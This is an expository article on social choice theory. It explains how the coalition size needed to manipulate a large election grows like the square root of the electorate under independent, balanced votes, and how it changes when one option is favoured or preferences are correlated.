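# How Correlated and Unequal Preferences Change the Size of Coalition Needed to Manipulate a Large Vote

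## Elections, coalitions and models of how votes are drawn

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Voters can sometimes manipulate these rules by misstating their preferences to get a better result, and a group who do this together can achieve what none of them could alone. A well-known result is that the group needs to be about the square root of the number of voters, which is a thousand people in an electorate of a million. This result assumes that voters make up their minds independently and that no option starts with an advantage. Without those assumptions, the required size can change by orders of magnitude.

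### Profiles and voting rules

A profile is the full list of voters' rankings of the options in one election, and a voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner. Different rules can return different winners from the same profile. Procaccia and Singh (2026), in *Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, give an example with 100 voters and five options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
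|---|---|
| 33 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 16 | B, D, C, E, A |
| 3 | C, D, B, A, E |
| 8 | C, E, B, D, A |
| 18 | D, E, C, B, A |
| 22 | E, C, B, D, A |

Plurality counts only first places. Option A has 33 and the runner-up, E, has 22, so A wins even though 64 of the 100 voters put A last. The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to zero. Here B wins with 247 points, and C is second with 244. In each round, instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot. C is removed first, then B, then E, and D beats A in the last round by 67 to 33.

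C is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head comparison. It beats B by 51 to 49 and each of the others by at least 60 to 40. Some rules always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, but there may be none. For example, if three voters rank three options A-B-C, C-A-B and B-C-A, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda's and Condorcet's approaches as still open.

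All these counts assume that the ballots are sincere. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) starts from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, every voting rule that lets at least three options win is either manipulable or a dictatorship, where one fixed voter decides the result. A rule is manipulable if, in at least one profile, a single voter can get a result she prefers by submitting a ranking other than her true one.

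Procaccia (2026) gives a small example of manipulation under the Borda count in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*. Two voters rank four options B-A-C-D and a third ranks them A-B-C-D, so B beats A by eight points to seven. If the third voter submits A-C-D-B instead, B falls to six points and A, her favourite, wins. Borda answered this sort of objection by saying that he had designed his rule for honest men.

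The theorem guarantees that such a profile exists but doesn't show how often one occurs. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, makes the same point about influence in general. Unless a rule always picks the same winner, there is some profile in which one voter can change the result. We therefore learn almost nothing about a large election from the worst case, and it is more useful to measure how likely such profiles are.

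### Manipulation and margin of victory

In coalitional manipulation, a group of voters misreport their rankings while everyone else votes as before, and every member of the group prefers the new winner to the winner under sincere voting. The margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently, whether or not they prefer the new winner.

In the 100-voter profile, the smallest manipulating coalition under plurality is twice the margin of victory, leaving aside how the rule breaks ties. A leads E by 33 votes to 22. If six of A's supporters switched to E, E would win by 28 to 27, so the margin of victory is six. But A's supporters have no reason to switch, since they already have their favourite. The voters with a motive are those who prefer E to A but currently vote for another option, such as the 18 who rank D first and E second. When one of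 them switches to E, the gap closes by one vote, rather than the two it would close if an A supporter switched, so eleven of them are needed for a tie and twelve for a win.

*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) notes that nobody can manipulate a plurality vote between two options, even if a single ballot decides it. This is because everyone who would prefer the other result is already voting for it.

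Any group that can manipulate can also change the winner, so the margin of victory is never larger than the smallest manipulating coalition. A proof that small groups cannot change the winner therefore also rules out manipulation by small groups. But a small margin alone does not show that anyone with a motive to change the winner can do so. Mossel and colleagues use "coalitional manipulation" for a coalition's attempt to elect a given candidate, whether or not its members prefer that candidate, while Xia and Durand both include that preference in their definitions.

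The definition also assumes that everyone outside the coalition keeps their vote unchanged, and it ignores how hundreds of strangers would coordinate. Both are fair objections if the definition is read as a forecast of what voters will do. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) offers a second reading to which these objections don't apply. After the count, sincere voters may find that they could have had a better result by voting differently, and that regret can damage trust in the election whether or not anybody organised.

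### Some coalition, a given coalition, a coalition of any size

"Can a coalition change the result?" is ambiguous, and the answers differ enough to cause real confusion.

In one version of the problem, we fix a size B and ask whether some coalition of at most B voters can succeed. We choose the members after seeing the votes, so we can pick the voters best able to change the result. In the 100-voter profile with B = 12, twelve of the voters who rank D first and E second can succeed under plurality. Xia's results are for this version.

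In another version, the coalition's members are fixed in advance. Suppose the twelve are all supporters of E. If they all switched to D, it would have only 30 votes, short of A's 33. So these twelve cannot change the result, although another twelve voters in the same profile could. Mossel and colleagues use separate probabilities for a given coalition and for some coalition of the same size, and the first can never exceed the second. The given coalition is the natural model of an organisation with a membership list, while "some coalition" suits an outsider who can see all the preferences and recruit any voters.

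Durand puts no limit on coalition size and asks whether any group could elect a candidate whom all its members prefer to the winner. Under plurality, such a group exists if the people who prefer some rival to the winner outnumber the winner's votes, since they can all vote for that rival. In the 100-voter profile, 67 people prefer B to A and A has 33 votes, so A is exposed. If no such group exists, the profile is safe from coalitions of every size. If one does exist, manipulation may still require a third of the electorate, which poses little practical threat. Durand points out that limiting coalition size also has a weakness. Under the standard assumptions, the likelihood of manipulation grows with the limit in the same way for many common rules, so it gives no basis for preferring one rule to another.

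### Where the profile comes from

In a single known profile, the size of coalition needed to manipulate the vote does not depend on chance. If 600,000 of a million voters put one option first, no coalition can manipulate a plurality vote, since at most 400,000 people would prefer anything else. If the leader is one vote ahead and a third option has supporters who prefer the runner-up, two of them can change the result by voting for the runner-up. The square root of the number of voters, a thousand, is the wrong coalition size for both elections.

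A statement such as "a coalition of √n suffices" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies which profiles are likely. A preference model does this by giving a procedure for drawing a random profile. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) uses the older name "statistical culture". The model determines the probability that some coalition of size B succeeds when n voters' rankings are drawn from it. The coalition threshold is the coalition size, as a function of n, at which that probability stops being negligible as n grows. The threshold may change with the model even when the voting rule and the number of voters stay the same.

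The oldest and most common model is impartial culture, in which each voter independently draws a ranking and all rankings are equally likely. With three options, each of the six rankings has probability one sixth. The model combines the assumption that votes are independent, so one person's vote doesn't help predict another's, with the assumption that they are balanced, so no option has an edge before voting starts.

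The wider class of independent and identically distributed votes (i.i.d. for short) keeps the independence and gives up the balance. Every voter still draws separately from one common distribution, but that distribution may favour some rankings over others. The remaining models in common use depart from impartial culture in one direction or the other:

| Model | How the rankings arise | Independent votes? | One ranking favoured from the start? |
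|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows model | Votes scatter around a central ranking and become rarer with each swap away from it | Yes, given the centre | Yes |
| Perturbed Culture | Each voter takes a reference ranking with probability θ and a uniformly random one otherwise | Yes | Yes |
| Impartial anonymous culture | Every possible tally of rankings is equally likely | No | No |
| Urn model | Each drawn ranking goes back into the urn with extra copies | No | No |

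Impartial culture is a special case of all but one of these models. The urn model reduces to it when no extra copies are added, the Mallows model when votes do not depend on the central ranking, and Perturbed Culture when θ is zero. Impartial anonymous culture is an urn model with one extra copy added after each draw.

Xia reports that impartial culture is widely criticized as an unrealistic model of voters, and Szufa and colleagues agree. They also cite a survey of more than 160 papers with numerical experiments on elections, published between 2009 and 2023. Nearly two thirds of the papers used only synthetic profiles, and among those that dealt with rankings, about half used a single source of data. Szufa and colleagues add that many researchers seem to choose a model by intuition or because earlier papers used it.

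There is still a reasonable argument for using impartial culture to refute general claims. Mossel and colleagues consider the claim that good voting rules are typically hard to manipulate, meaning that a computer would struggle to find the right ballots. If manipulation is easy under a model as plain as impartial culture, anyone defending the claim has to rule that model out by some artificial condition. This argument does not extend to predicting how many people could swing a particular election, because the accuracy of that prediction depends largely on how realistic the model is.

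A small change to the model can determine whether a large electorate is almost certain to have a Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner tends to a positive number as the electorate grows. If the distribution is tilted even slightly towards one ranking, that probability tends to zero. Durand compares the two results in his 2026 paper and observes that real datasets nearly always contain a Condorcet winner, so the tilted model matches the data better on this point, although it is just as stylised.

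### The 45–45–10 contest

The models can be compared on one example, in which a million voters choose between options a, b and c by plurality. The expected shares of first preferences are 45 per cent each for a and b, and 10 per cent for c. About 50,000 of c's supporters rank a second and about 50,000 rank b second. Almost all supporters of a and b rank c last.

Suppose a finishes ahead. Only the 50,000 or so voters who rank c first and b second can manipulate. Each of them who votes for b instead of c narrows the gap between a and b by one vote. Supporters of b also want b to win but are already voting for b, and supporters of a want a to win. If b finishes ahead, the other 50,000 supporters of c, who prefer a to b, can manipulate in favor of a in the same way.

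If a leads by 800 votes, 801 of these voters can elect b, whereas the margin of victory is 401, because each voter who switches from a to b cuts the lead by two. If a leads by more than about 50,000, b's friends cannot elect b, because there are no more supporters of c to recruit. Option c is no threat to a as long as the other voters rank it last. If all of b's supporters ranked c second, they and c's supporters would make up 55 per cent of the electorate and could elect c over a by all voting for it. Electing c would take about 350,000 recruits or more, so this possibility matters for Durand's question about coalitions of any size but hardly matters for coalitions of a few thousand.

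A coalition chosen at random before the election can close a much smaller gap than a hand-picked one if its members act only on their own preferences. Among 1,000 people chosen at random, only about 50 will rank c first and b second, so they can close a gap of about 50 votes by switching to b. If all 1,000 vote for b regardless of what they want, as in the set-up of Mossel and colleagues, the 450 or so who would have voted for a move the gap by two votes each and the 100 or so supporters of c move it by one each, for a total of about 1,000. A recruiter who can pick any 1,000 of the 50,000 voters who rank c first and b second also moves the gap by 1,000, and all of those recruits prefer b to a.

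The size of the coalition needed therefore depends on the gap between the final counts for a and b. Their expected shares are equal, but their counts in any one election will differ, and the typical lead depends on how the million voters make their choices.

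## Why independent, balanced votes give a square-root threshold

Suppose each of the million voters in the 45–45–10 contest chooses independently, with a 45 per cent chance of voting for a, 45 per cent for b and 10 per cent for c. The winner's lead is then usually less than a thousand votes.

### The lead as a sum of a million small terms

Each vote for a counts as +1, each vote for b as −1 and each vote for c as 0. The sum of these values is a's lead over b, which is negative when b is ahead. A single value has a mean of 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9.

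When terms are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so the lead has a variance of 900,000. Its mean is zero, so its typical size is measured by its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, or about 949 votes. For n voters the standard deviation is √(0.9n), which is where the square root in the result comes from.

The calculation assumes that votes are both independent and balanced. If votes were correlated, the variance would also include a term for every pair of voters. A million voters form about 500 billion pairs, so even a very weak correlation could add more to the variance than the million individual terms do. If *a* had an advantage, its expected lead would grow in proportion to n, which is much faster than √n.

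A coalition of B voters who rank c first and the runner-up second can move the lead by B votes, so it can succeed when the lead is smaller than B. For a sum of this many independent terms, the normal curve gives the probability of that very accurately:

| Coalition size | Multiple of the standard deviation | Elections in which it can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 8.4% |
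| 500 | 0.53 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 71% |
| 2,000 | 2.11 | 96.5% |
| 3,000 | 3.16 | 99.8% |

The normal curve is nearly flat around its centre, so at first the chance of success rises in proportion to the size of the coalition. Each recruit adds about 0.08 percentage points to that chance until the coalition reaches several hundred, after which the gains shrink. About 50,000 voters rank c first and the runner-up second, so there are enough potential recruits to overturn any plausible lead. A lead of 50,000 would be more than fifty standard deviations from the mean.

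With 100 million voters, the standard deviation would be about 9,490 votes. The coalition has to be ten times as large as in an electorate of one million, but its share of the voters is only a tenth as large.

Counting a coalition in other ways changes the size needed only by a factor that doesn't depend on n, so that size still grows like √n. Supporters of the leader count double if they are willing to switch, so 500 of them could have the same effect as 1,000 supporters of c. A thousand people chosen at random who act only on their own preferences include about 50 useful voters, so they can succeed in about 4 per cent of elections. A random group would need about 20,000 members to match 1,000 hand-picked ones.

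### From plurality to almost every common rule

The earliest general result is a 1979 proof, which Xia credits to Peleg, that covers all positional scoring rules. These rules award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, and they include plurality and the Borda count. Peleg showed that if votes are i.i.d. from a distribution that gives every ranking positive probability, the chance that a single voter can manipulate tends to zero as the number of voters n grows. He added in a footnote that the same holds for any coalition that grows more slowly than √n.

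Peleg's result doesn't require balance. If voters favor one option on average, the gaps between options tend to be wider, so small coalitions succeed even less often. Balance does matter for the claim that a coalition somewhat larger than √n can succeed.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, asked whether manipulation is usually hard to compute. They showed that for scoring rules and a wide range of distributions, one can nearly always tell from a coalition's size alone whether it will succeed. The probability that the coalition can change the result tends to zero if its size grows more slowly than √n, and the probability that it can elect any option it likes tends to one if its size grows faster than √n.

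Slinko, in *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?*, proved a bound for every coalition size under impartial culture, and did so by counting profiles, without the normal curve. His proof covers scoring rules that give strictly fewer points for each lower place, which includes Borda but not plurality. It has three steps:

1. Take two options, a and b, and ask how many profiles give a a lead of exactly K points. Fix how every voter ranks the options other than a, and vary only where each voter places a. Moving a up a ballot raises a's score and never raises b's, so it always changes the lead. Two profiles with the same lead therefore cannot differ only by upward moves of a.
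2. A combinatorial theorem limits the size of any collection of profiles with this property to a constant divided by √n, as a share of all the possibilities. No exact lead can be more likely than that.
3. If first place earns w points, k voters can change each option's score by at most kw, so they can only overturn a lead of 2kw or less. About 4kw whole numbers, positive or negative, lie in that range. Adding up their probabilities, and then adding over all pairs of options, gives a bound of the form Dk/√n.

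The constant D depends on the rule and the number of options but not on n or k. Slinko counted every profile in which k voters could change the winner, regardless of their preferences, so the bound applies to the margin of victory as well as to manipulation. He also cited a much smaller bound, proportional to k/n, for impartial anonymous culture, where votes are correlated.

Instant-runoff voting and most rules that elect Condorcet winners are not scoring rules. Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, defined a larger class that includes them. Under a generalized scoring rule, each ballot adds a list of scores to running totals, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. For instant-runoff voting, the list can record which option the ballot would count for in every possible set of remaining options, so the totals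 determine which option is eliminated in each round. Xia and Conitzer knew of no commonly studied rule outside the class, but Mossel and colleagues later named one, Dodgson's rule.

Xia and Conitzer showed that a coalition of about n^p voters, with p below one half, succeeds with probability at most of order n^(p − 1/2). In an electorate of a million, a coalition of n^(1/4) has about 32 members, and the bound is of order 3 per cent. In the 45–45–10 contest, the same coalition would succeed in 2.7 per cent of elections.

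Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, reports their result that, for uniformly distributed votes and p above one half, the probability of failure shrinks exponentially in n^(2p − 1) and a simple greedy procedure finds the ballots to cast. Xia's later summary gives a faster rate, exponential in n. Walsh's rate matches the normal approximation, under which the chance of a lead greater than B in the 45–45–10 contest falls roughly like e^(−B²/(1.8n)).

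### What each assumption does in the proof

Mossel and colleagues extended the result about large coalitions to any rule that meets four assumptions:

- The number of options, m, stays fixed as the electorate grows.
- The rule is anonymous, meaning that it treats all voters alike.
- Votes are i.i.d., and every ranking has probability at least δ, for some δ above zero.
- Every option wins with probability at least ε, for some ε above zero that does not depend on n.

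The proof uses the smallest number of ballots that would have to change in a random profile for a given option, a, to win. One voter's ballot can affect this number by at most one, and the voters choose independently, so a standard inequality shows that the number rarely differs from its average by more than a few multiples of √n. This bound depends on independence, because the number could vary by a large fraction of n if voters' choices were correlated.

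The assumption that every option can win limits the average number of ballots that must change for a to win. This number is zero whenever a already wins, which happens with probability at least ε. If the average were far above √n, a value of zero would be less likely than that. The average is therefore at most √(n ln(2/ε)), and almost every profile is within a few multiples of √n ballots of a victory for a. The same is true for every other option.

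The bound depends only weakly on ε. In an electorate of a million, an option with a one-in-a-million chance of winning is, on average, no more than about 3,800 ballots from victory. But the argument requires ε to stay fixed as n grows. If one option has a constant advantage, however slight, the other options' chances shrink towards zero, and the argument no longer shows that a coalition of order √n could make them win.

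So far, we know that some group of voters could elect a, but a coalition fixed in advance might not include the right people. Since every ranking has probability at least δ, a fixed coalition that is larger by a suitable factor will almost certainly contain enough voters with each ranking. Because the voting rule is anonymous, it doesn't matter which voters with a given ranking change their ballots. With m fixed, there are only m! rankings, so the small risks of having too few voters with any one ranking still add up to a small risk.

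This argument gives the right order of growth but a very poor estimate of the number of voters needed. Mossel and colleagues give a formula for a multiple of √n that is sufficient. With three options, impartial culture and a 90 per cent chance of success, the multiple is about 386, or 386,000 people in an electorate of a million. A direct calculation with the normal curve shows that under plurality about 1,700 would be enough if they all voted for the coalition's chosen option.

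The 45–45–10 contest doesn't strictly meet the assumptions, because c has practically no chance of winning. Mossel and colleagues exclude such options, since electing one would take a coalition proportional to n, and the result still holds among the options with a real chance of winning. The requirement that every ranking be possible can also be relaxed in some cases. In one example they describe, voters are spread evenly along a left–right line with the options at evenly spaced points, so some rankings never occur, but the same results hold with different constants.

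The four assumptions are not enough to prove that small coalitions are powerless. In a counterexample from Mossel and colleagues, the options are numbered from 1 to m, and the rule adds up the numbers of all the voters' first choices, divides by m and uses the remainder to pick the winner. This treats every voter alike, yet any single voter can always elect any option. Nobody would use such a rule, but a proof has to exclude it, so their result for small coalitions covers only generalized scoring rules.

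A profile can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each ranking. Under a generalized scoring rule, the boundaries between one winner and another are flat. For example, a and b tie under plurality wherever their shares of first places are equal. A coalition of k voters can move the point a distance of order k/n, while independent voting scatters it over a distance of order 1/√n. The chance that the point falls close enough to a boundary for the coalition to move it across is therefore at most of order k/√n.

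Between the two regimes, when the coalition has c√n members for a constant c, its chance of success rises smoothly from zero to one as c increases. Mossel and colleagues proved this for all generalized scoring rules under their four assumptions, both for a given coalition and for the chance that some coalition of that size can succeed. Walsh had already found the same pattern in simulations of the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one option and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. He simulated n voters who chose at random among three options, gave their vetoes random weights, and added a coalition of M more voters who wanted a particular option to win. Over 10,000 trials per setting, the success rate closely followed 1 − ⅔e^(−M/√n), which starts at one third because the favoured option sometimes wins without help. Computer scientists care whether the transition is smooth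 because the hardest instances of many problems cluster around an abrupt one. Walsh's program found manipulations easily even at the critical size.

### The exact order and the constants

Earlier work had shown that under impartial culture with n voters, the chance that a single voter can manipulate the result is at most of order 1/√n for many rules. For instant-runoff voting and for scoring rules other than plurality, the best proven lower bound was far smaller, of order 1/n⁶⁷. With a million voters, that is about 10⁻⁴⁰², so the bound did not rule out that manipulation is practically impossible.

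Xia closed the gap in 2023. Under impartial culture with a fixed number of options, three or more, the probability that some coalition of at most B voters can manipulate is Θ(min{B/√n, 1}) once n is large enough. The symbol Θ means that the probability lies between two constant multiples of the expression in brackets. The result applies to every B from one upwards and covers these rules:

- scoring rules with whole-number points, including plurality, Borda and veto
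- instant-runoff voting
- ranked pairs, Schulze, maximin and Copeland, all of which elect the Condorcet winner if there is one

The same expression holds for the margin of victory, so requiring every member of the coalition to prefer the new winner changes the probability by at most a constant factor.

Xia derived this from a more general theorem that also covers distributions favouring one option. The constants can grow exponentially with the number of options, so the formula is a poor guide to any single election with many options. The formula also gives the probability of electing any preferred option, which will usually be the runner-up. Electing the last-placed option is harder, because a coalition can only do this if all the scores are close together. For scoring rules other than veto, Xia showed that the probability of this is of order (B/√n)^(m − 1) while B is below √n. With three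 options and a coalition of a tenth of √n, that is of order 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for manipulation in general.

Since the common rules share the same order of growth, any difference between them has to come from the constants. Slinko had conjectured that the average size of the smallest manipulating coalition would be a constant times √n. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, worked out such constants for scoring rules under impartial culture. They divided the winner's lead in points by the most that any one willing voter can take off it, and called the result the threshold coalition size. Its average, divided by √n, tends to these values:

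| Rule | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | 6 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.488 | 0.366 | 0.299 | 0.255 | 0.170 |
| Borda | 0.846 | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.292 | 0.203 |
| Approve exactly half the options, rounded down | 0.488 | 0.423 | 0.366 | 0.343 | 0.284 |

With three options and a million voters, the average coalition needed is 488 people under plurality and 846 under Borda. The difference arises mainly because, if first place earns one point under both rules, each manipulator can cut the lead by a whole point under plurality but by only half a point under Borda. Scores are slightly less spread out under Borda, but not by enough to cancel this effect. Pritchard and Slinko proved that Borda has the largest constant of any scoring rule for three or four options, and that approving half the options has the largest for five or more.

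The corresponding average in the 45–45–10 contest is about 757. It is higher than 488 because only two options have a chance of winning, whereas under impartial culture all three are evenly matched and the top two tend to finish closer together. Adding more evenly matched options narrows that gap further, so the constants fall from left to right.

A coalition that closes the gap between the top two options may still fail, because its insincere ballots may lift a third option past both. Pritchard and Slinko showed that this hardly matters in large electorates for plurality, Borda and the approval rules in the table. But they found that the average size of the smallest successful coalition can become arbitrarily large for rules close to veto, so they preferred to compare rules by the threshold.

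An earlier simulation by Chamberlin, with 1,000 voters and three options, found average coalition sizes of 12.4 for plurality and 15.4 for Borda, while the constants predict 15.4 and 26.8. Pritchard and Slinko suggest the discrepancy arises because Chamberlin averaged only over profiles in which all four of the rules he tested were manipulable, about 30 per cent of the total. Such profiles may well be easier to manipulate than most.

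An average can also hide differences between small and large coalitions, so Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, calculated the whole distribution of the smallest manipulating coalition's size divided by √n. With three options, plurality and veto are about equally exposed to coalitions smaller than 0.25√n, and Borda is less exposed than either. With coalitions of 2√n voters, plurality and Borda elections are very likely to be manipulable, but only about half of veto elections are. Plurality is more exposed than Borda at every coalition size. With five options, the differences between the common rules are small.

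### If nobody believes impartial culture

Mossel and colleagues use impartial culture and other i.i.d. models only to show that manipulation is easy under some natural distributions. They do not claim that impartial culture describes electorates, and they call even the broader i.i.d. assumption restrictive.

Walsh's experiments give this reply some support. He found a case where working out the right ballots was hard, but it was contrived. Every voter outside the coalition vetoed the coalition's favourite, and the coalition's vetoes had exactly twice the total weight of the outside voters' vetoes. To succeed, the coalition had to split its vetoes into two groups of exactly equal weight. The problem became easy again when Walsh let one outside voter, with a veto about as heavy as a coalition member's, choose at random.

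Pritchard and Wilson used the model for a different reason. Because it favours no option, it produces close elections, where manipulation is a realistic concern. They wanted to study such elections, and accepted that those in a more realistic model might not resemble those in impartial culture. They also warned that the model is least convincing when there are many options, since it treats all of them as about equally popular.

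The lower bound on the coalition threshold does not depend on impartial culture. Xia proved that for every generalized scoring rule with a fixed number of options, the chance that a coalition of B voters can manipulate is at most of order B/√n whenever votes are independent and every ranking has at least some fixed minimum probability. Different voters can have different distributions. A favoured option can raise the coalition threshold above √n, but no probabilities that meet these conditions can lower it below √n.

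## What happens when one option is favoured

In the 45–45–10 contest, a coalition of about a thousand voters can usually manipulate the result. If *a* starts one percentage point ahead, the coalition needs about ten thousand voters, and if *a* starts eight points ahead, no coalition can succeed. Votes are still independent in both cases, and only the balance between *a* and *b* has changed.

### A fixed advantage outgrows the noise

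Suppose each of the million voters has a 45.5 per cent chance of voting for a, 44.5 per cent for b and 10 per cent for c, whose supporters still split evenly between a and b as second choice. Each vote now adds 0.01 to a's lead on average, so the expected lead is 10,000 votes. The standard deviation is still about 949, because the variance of a single vote falls only from 0.9 to 0.8999. The normal curve gives the chance that a coalition of voters who rank c first and b second can elect b:

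| Coalition size | Elections in which it can succeed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10²¹ |
| 5,000 | about 1 in 15 million |
| 8,000 | 1.8% |
| 9,000 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 11,000 | 85% |
| 12,000 | 98.2% |

A thousand voters could succeed in 71 per cent of elections when the contest was balanced. When option a is favoured, they need its lead to fall 9.5 standard deviations below its expected value. As the coalition grows, its chance of success still climbs from under 2 per cent to over 98 per cent within a range of about four standard deviations. Random variation affects the width of that range, but the expected lead determines where it lies.

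With 100 million voters and the same shares, the expected lead is a million votes and the standard deviation is about 9,490. The coalition needs a million members, again 1 per cent of the electorate. The coalition threshold is now proportional to n, whereas in a balanced contest the share of voters needed shrinks as the electorate grows.

Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that, for scoring rules and i.i.d. votes, if one option has a higher expected score than every other, any coalition whose share of the electorate shrinks towards zero almost surely fails. Its chance of success falls exponentially with the number of voters, n. Their result that a coalition larger than √n can choose the winner applies only among options that tie for the highest expected score.

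By the same calculation, b has about one chance in 10²⁵ of winning without manipulation. Few forecasters would treat a one-point lead as that safe. The extreme odds come from assuming that a million people decide independently and that we know their probabilities exactly, so the tiny chances in the table are only as credible as those assumptions.

### How small an advantage is enough

An advantage of δ in vote share produces an expected lead of δn votes, while random variation produces a lead of about √(0.9n). The two are equal when δ is 0.95/√n, which is about a tenth of a percentage point for a million voters. Around that point the contest leaves the square-root regime:

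| a's advantage, in percentage points | Coalition with an even chance of success | Chance that 1,000 voters can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 1,040 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 10⁻¹⁹% |

The even-chance coalition is still close to √n at a tenth of a point, but it grows to three times √n at three tenths, where almost all of it is needed to cancel the expected lead.

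Because the crossover depends on n, the same vote shares can be nearly balanced in a small electorate and lopsided in a large one. In a town of 10,000 voters with shares of 45.5, 44.5 and 10 per cent, the expected lead is 100 votes and the standard deviation is 95. A coalition of √n, or 100 people, can succeed about half the time. With the same shares and a million voters, a coalition of √n has almost no chance.

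The square-root result therefore covers elections in which the favoured option's advantage is at most a small multiple of 1/√n. This range is narrow for a large electorate, but it includes the elections that are close enough for a small group to change the outcome, so a result about balanced votes can still be useful to someone who expects most elections to be unbalanced.

### When too few voters are willing

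A larger advantage can also leave too few voters for a coalition to recruit. With shares of 49, 41 and 10 per cent, a's expected lead is 80,000 votes. Only about 50,000 voters rank c first and b second, and if all of them voted for b, a would still win by about 30,000. Random variation could close that gap only if the result were more than thirty standard deviations from its expected value. A coalition could not make c win either, since almost all supporters of a and b rank it last.

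In this contest, the limit is an advantage of five percentage points, which equals the share of voters willing to switch to b. Below this limit, the coalition needed is a fixed share of the electorate, and above it no coalition is large enough, even if a is well short of a majority.

The margin of victory doesn't have this ceiling. At 49–41–10, about 40,000 of a's supporters could elect b by switching, although they have no reason to. In the balanced contest, the two measures differed by at most a factor of two. Here the margin of victory is 4 per cent of the electorate, while the other measure is infinite.

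Durand studies coalitions of any size and looks for the boundary between elections that a fixed share of voters can manipulate and elections that no coalition can. For each voting rule, he checks whether a coalition could manipulate the expected profile, in which every ranking has exactly its expected share of voters. He can use this profile because the actual shares approach the expected ones as the electorate grows.

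### Zero, √n, n or infinity

These cases are exhaustive for a large class of voting rules. Xia proved in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012) that if votes are i.i.d. and the number of options is fixed, the number of votes that someone must change, add or delete to achieve a goal is almost always zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite. The theorem covers generalized scoring rules with whole-number scores and any distribution of votes. It applies to bribery, the margin of victory, and the smallest coalition whose members all prefer the new winner.

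The coalition needed has size zero if the goal is to elect an option that has already won, but never if the goal is to change the winner. The size category can also vary between elections drawn from the same distribution. For example, someone who wants b to win the 45–45–10 contest needs no votes in half of all elections and a number of order √n in the other half.

A generalized scoring rule picks the winner from the order of its running totals, and the proof has two steps:

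1. Compare the totals in pairs. If two totals have the same expected value, random variation separates them by an amount of order √n, and Xia treats them as "almost tied". If their expected values differ, the gap is of order n, and he treats them as "far away" from each other.
2. Look for the cheapest set of changes that puts the totals in an order that achieves the goal. If it is enough to rearrange almost-tied totals, the cost is of order √n. If at least one far-away pair has to change order, the cost is of order n. If no set of changes works, the cost is infinite.

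The second step needs care because changing one ballot may affect many totals at once. Xia writes the search as an integer linear program, where the goal is to find the smallest whole-number solution to a set of linear inequalities. A known theorem shows that if such a program has a solution, the size of the smallest one is at most a constant times the largest gap it has to close.

Coalition sizes of intermediate order, such as n^0.7, do not occur here because a fixed distribution leaves no gaps of intermediate size. They can occur under rules that are not generalized scoring rules. Xia's example is a skewed majority rule with two options, under which b wins only if it beats a by at least n^γ votes. If γ is 0.7 and a million voters are evenly divided, electing b takes about 7,900 changed votes. This rule is not a generalized scoring rule because duplicating every ballot can change its winner.

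In Xia's basic set-up, a strategist can make each kind of change any number of times. When the changes have to come from existing voters, they can run out, and the number needed may go from order n to infinite. This happens between 45.5–44.5–10 and 49–41–10.

Xia acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show how many voters are needed before the categories become accurate, or which category is most common. A single election can be hard to categorise, because a coalition of 3,000 in an electorate of a million is both three times √n and 0.3 per cent of n. We can only tell which category applies by asking how the coalition would have to grow if the electorate did.

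### The geometry of ties

The 2012 theorem gives the size of the coalition needed but not the probability that a coalition of a given size succeeds. Xia's 2023 paper gives that probability and also allows voters to have different distributions.

As in the geometric argument about small coalitions, a profile is a point that independent voting scatters around its expected position, the average electorate. In a strip of profiles on a's side of the boundary where a and b tie, a wins but some coalition could elect b. If 5 per cent of voters rank c first and b second, the strip extends to profiles in which a leads b by five percentage points.

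Where the average electorate lies relative to the boundary and the strip determines the chance of success:

| Position of the average electorate | Example | Chance that a coalition of B voters can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| On the boundary | 45–45–10 | Rises with B and levels off when B is of order √n |
| Inside the strip, away from the boundary | 45.5–44.5–10 | Exponentially small until B reaches a fixed share of n, then much larger |
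| Outside the strip | 49–41–10 | Exponentially small for every B |

In a fourth case, the chance is exactly zero because no profile of that size allows the manipulation. For example, under veto, no coalition can elect the last-placed option if all its members prefer that option to the winner.

Inside the strip, the fixed share, 1 per cent in the example, is the smallest that would move the average electorate to the boundary. Xia's theorem does not cover coalition sizes close to this share. In the contest, these sizes run from about 8,000 to 12,000 voters, and the chance of success rises from almost nothing to near certainty over that range.

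The chance of electing the last of three options is of order (B/√n)², rather than B/√n, because that option must overtake both of the others. The profile must therefore be within about B of a three-way tie, so it has to be close in two directions at once.

#### What the worst case means

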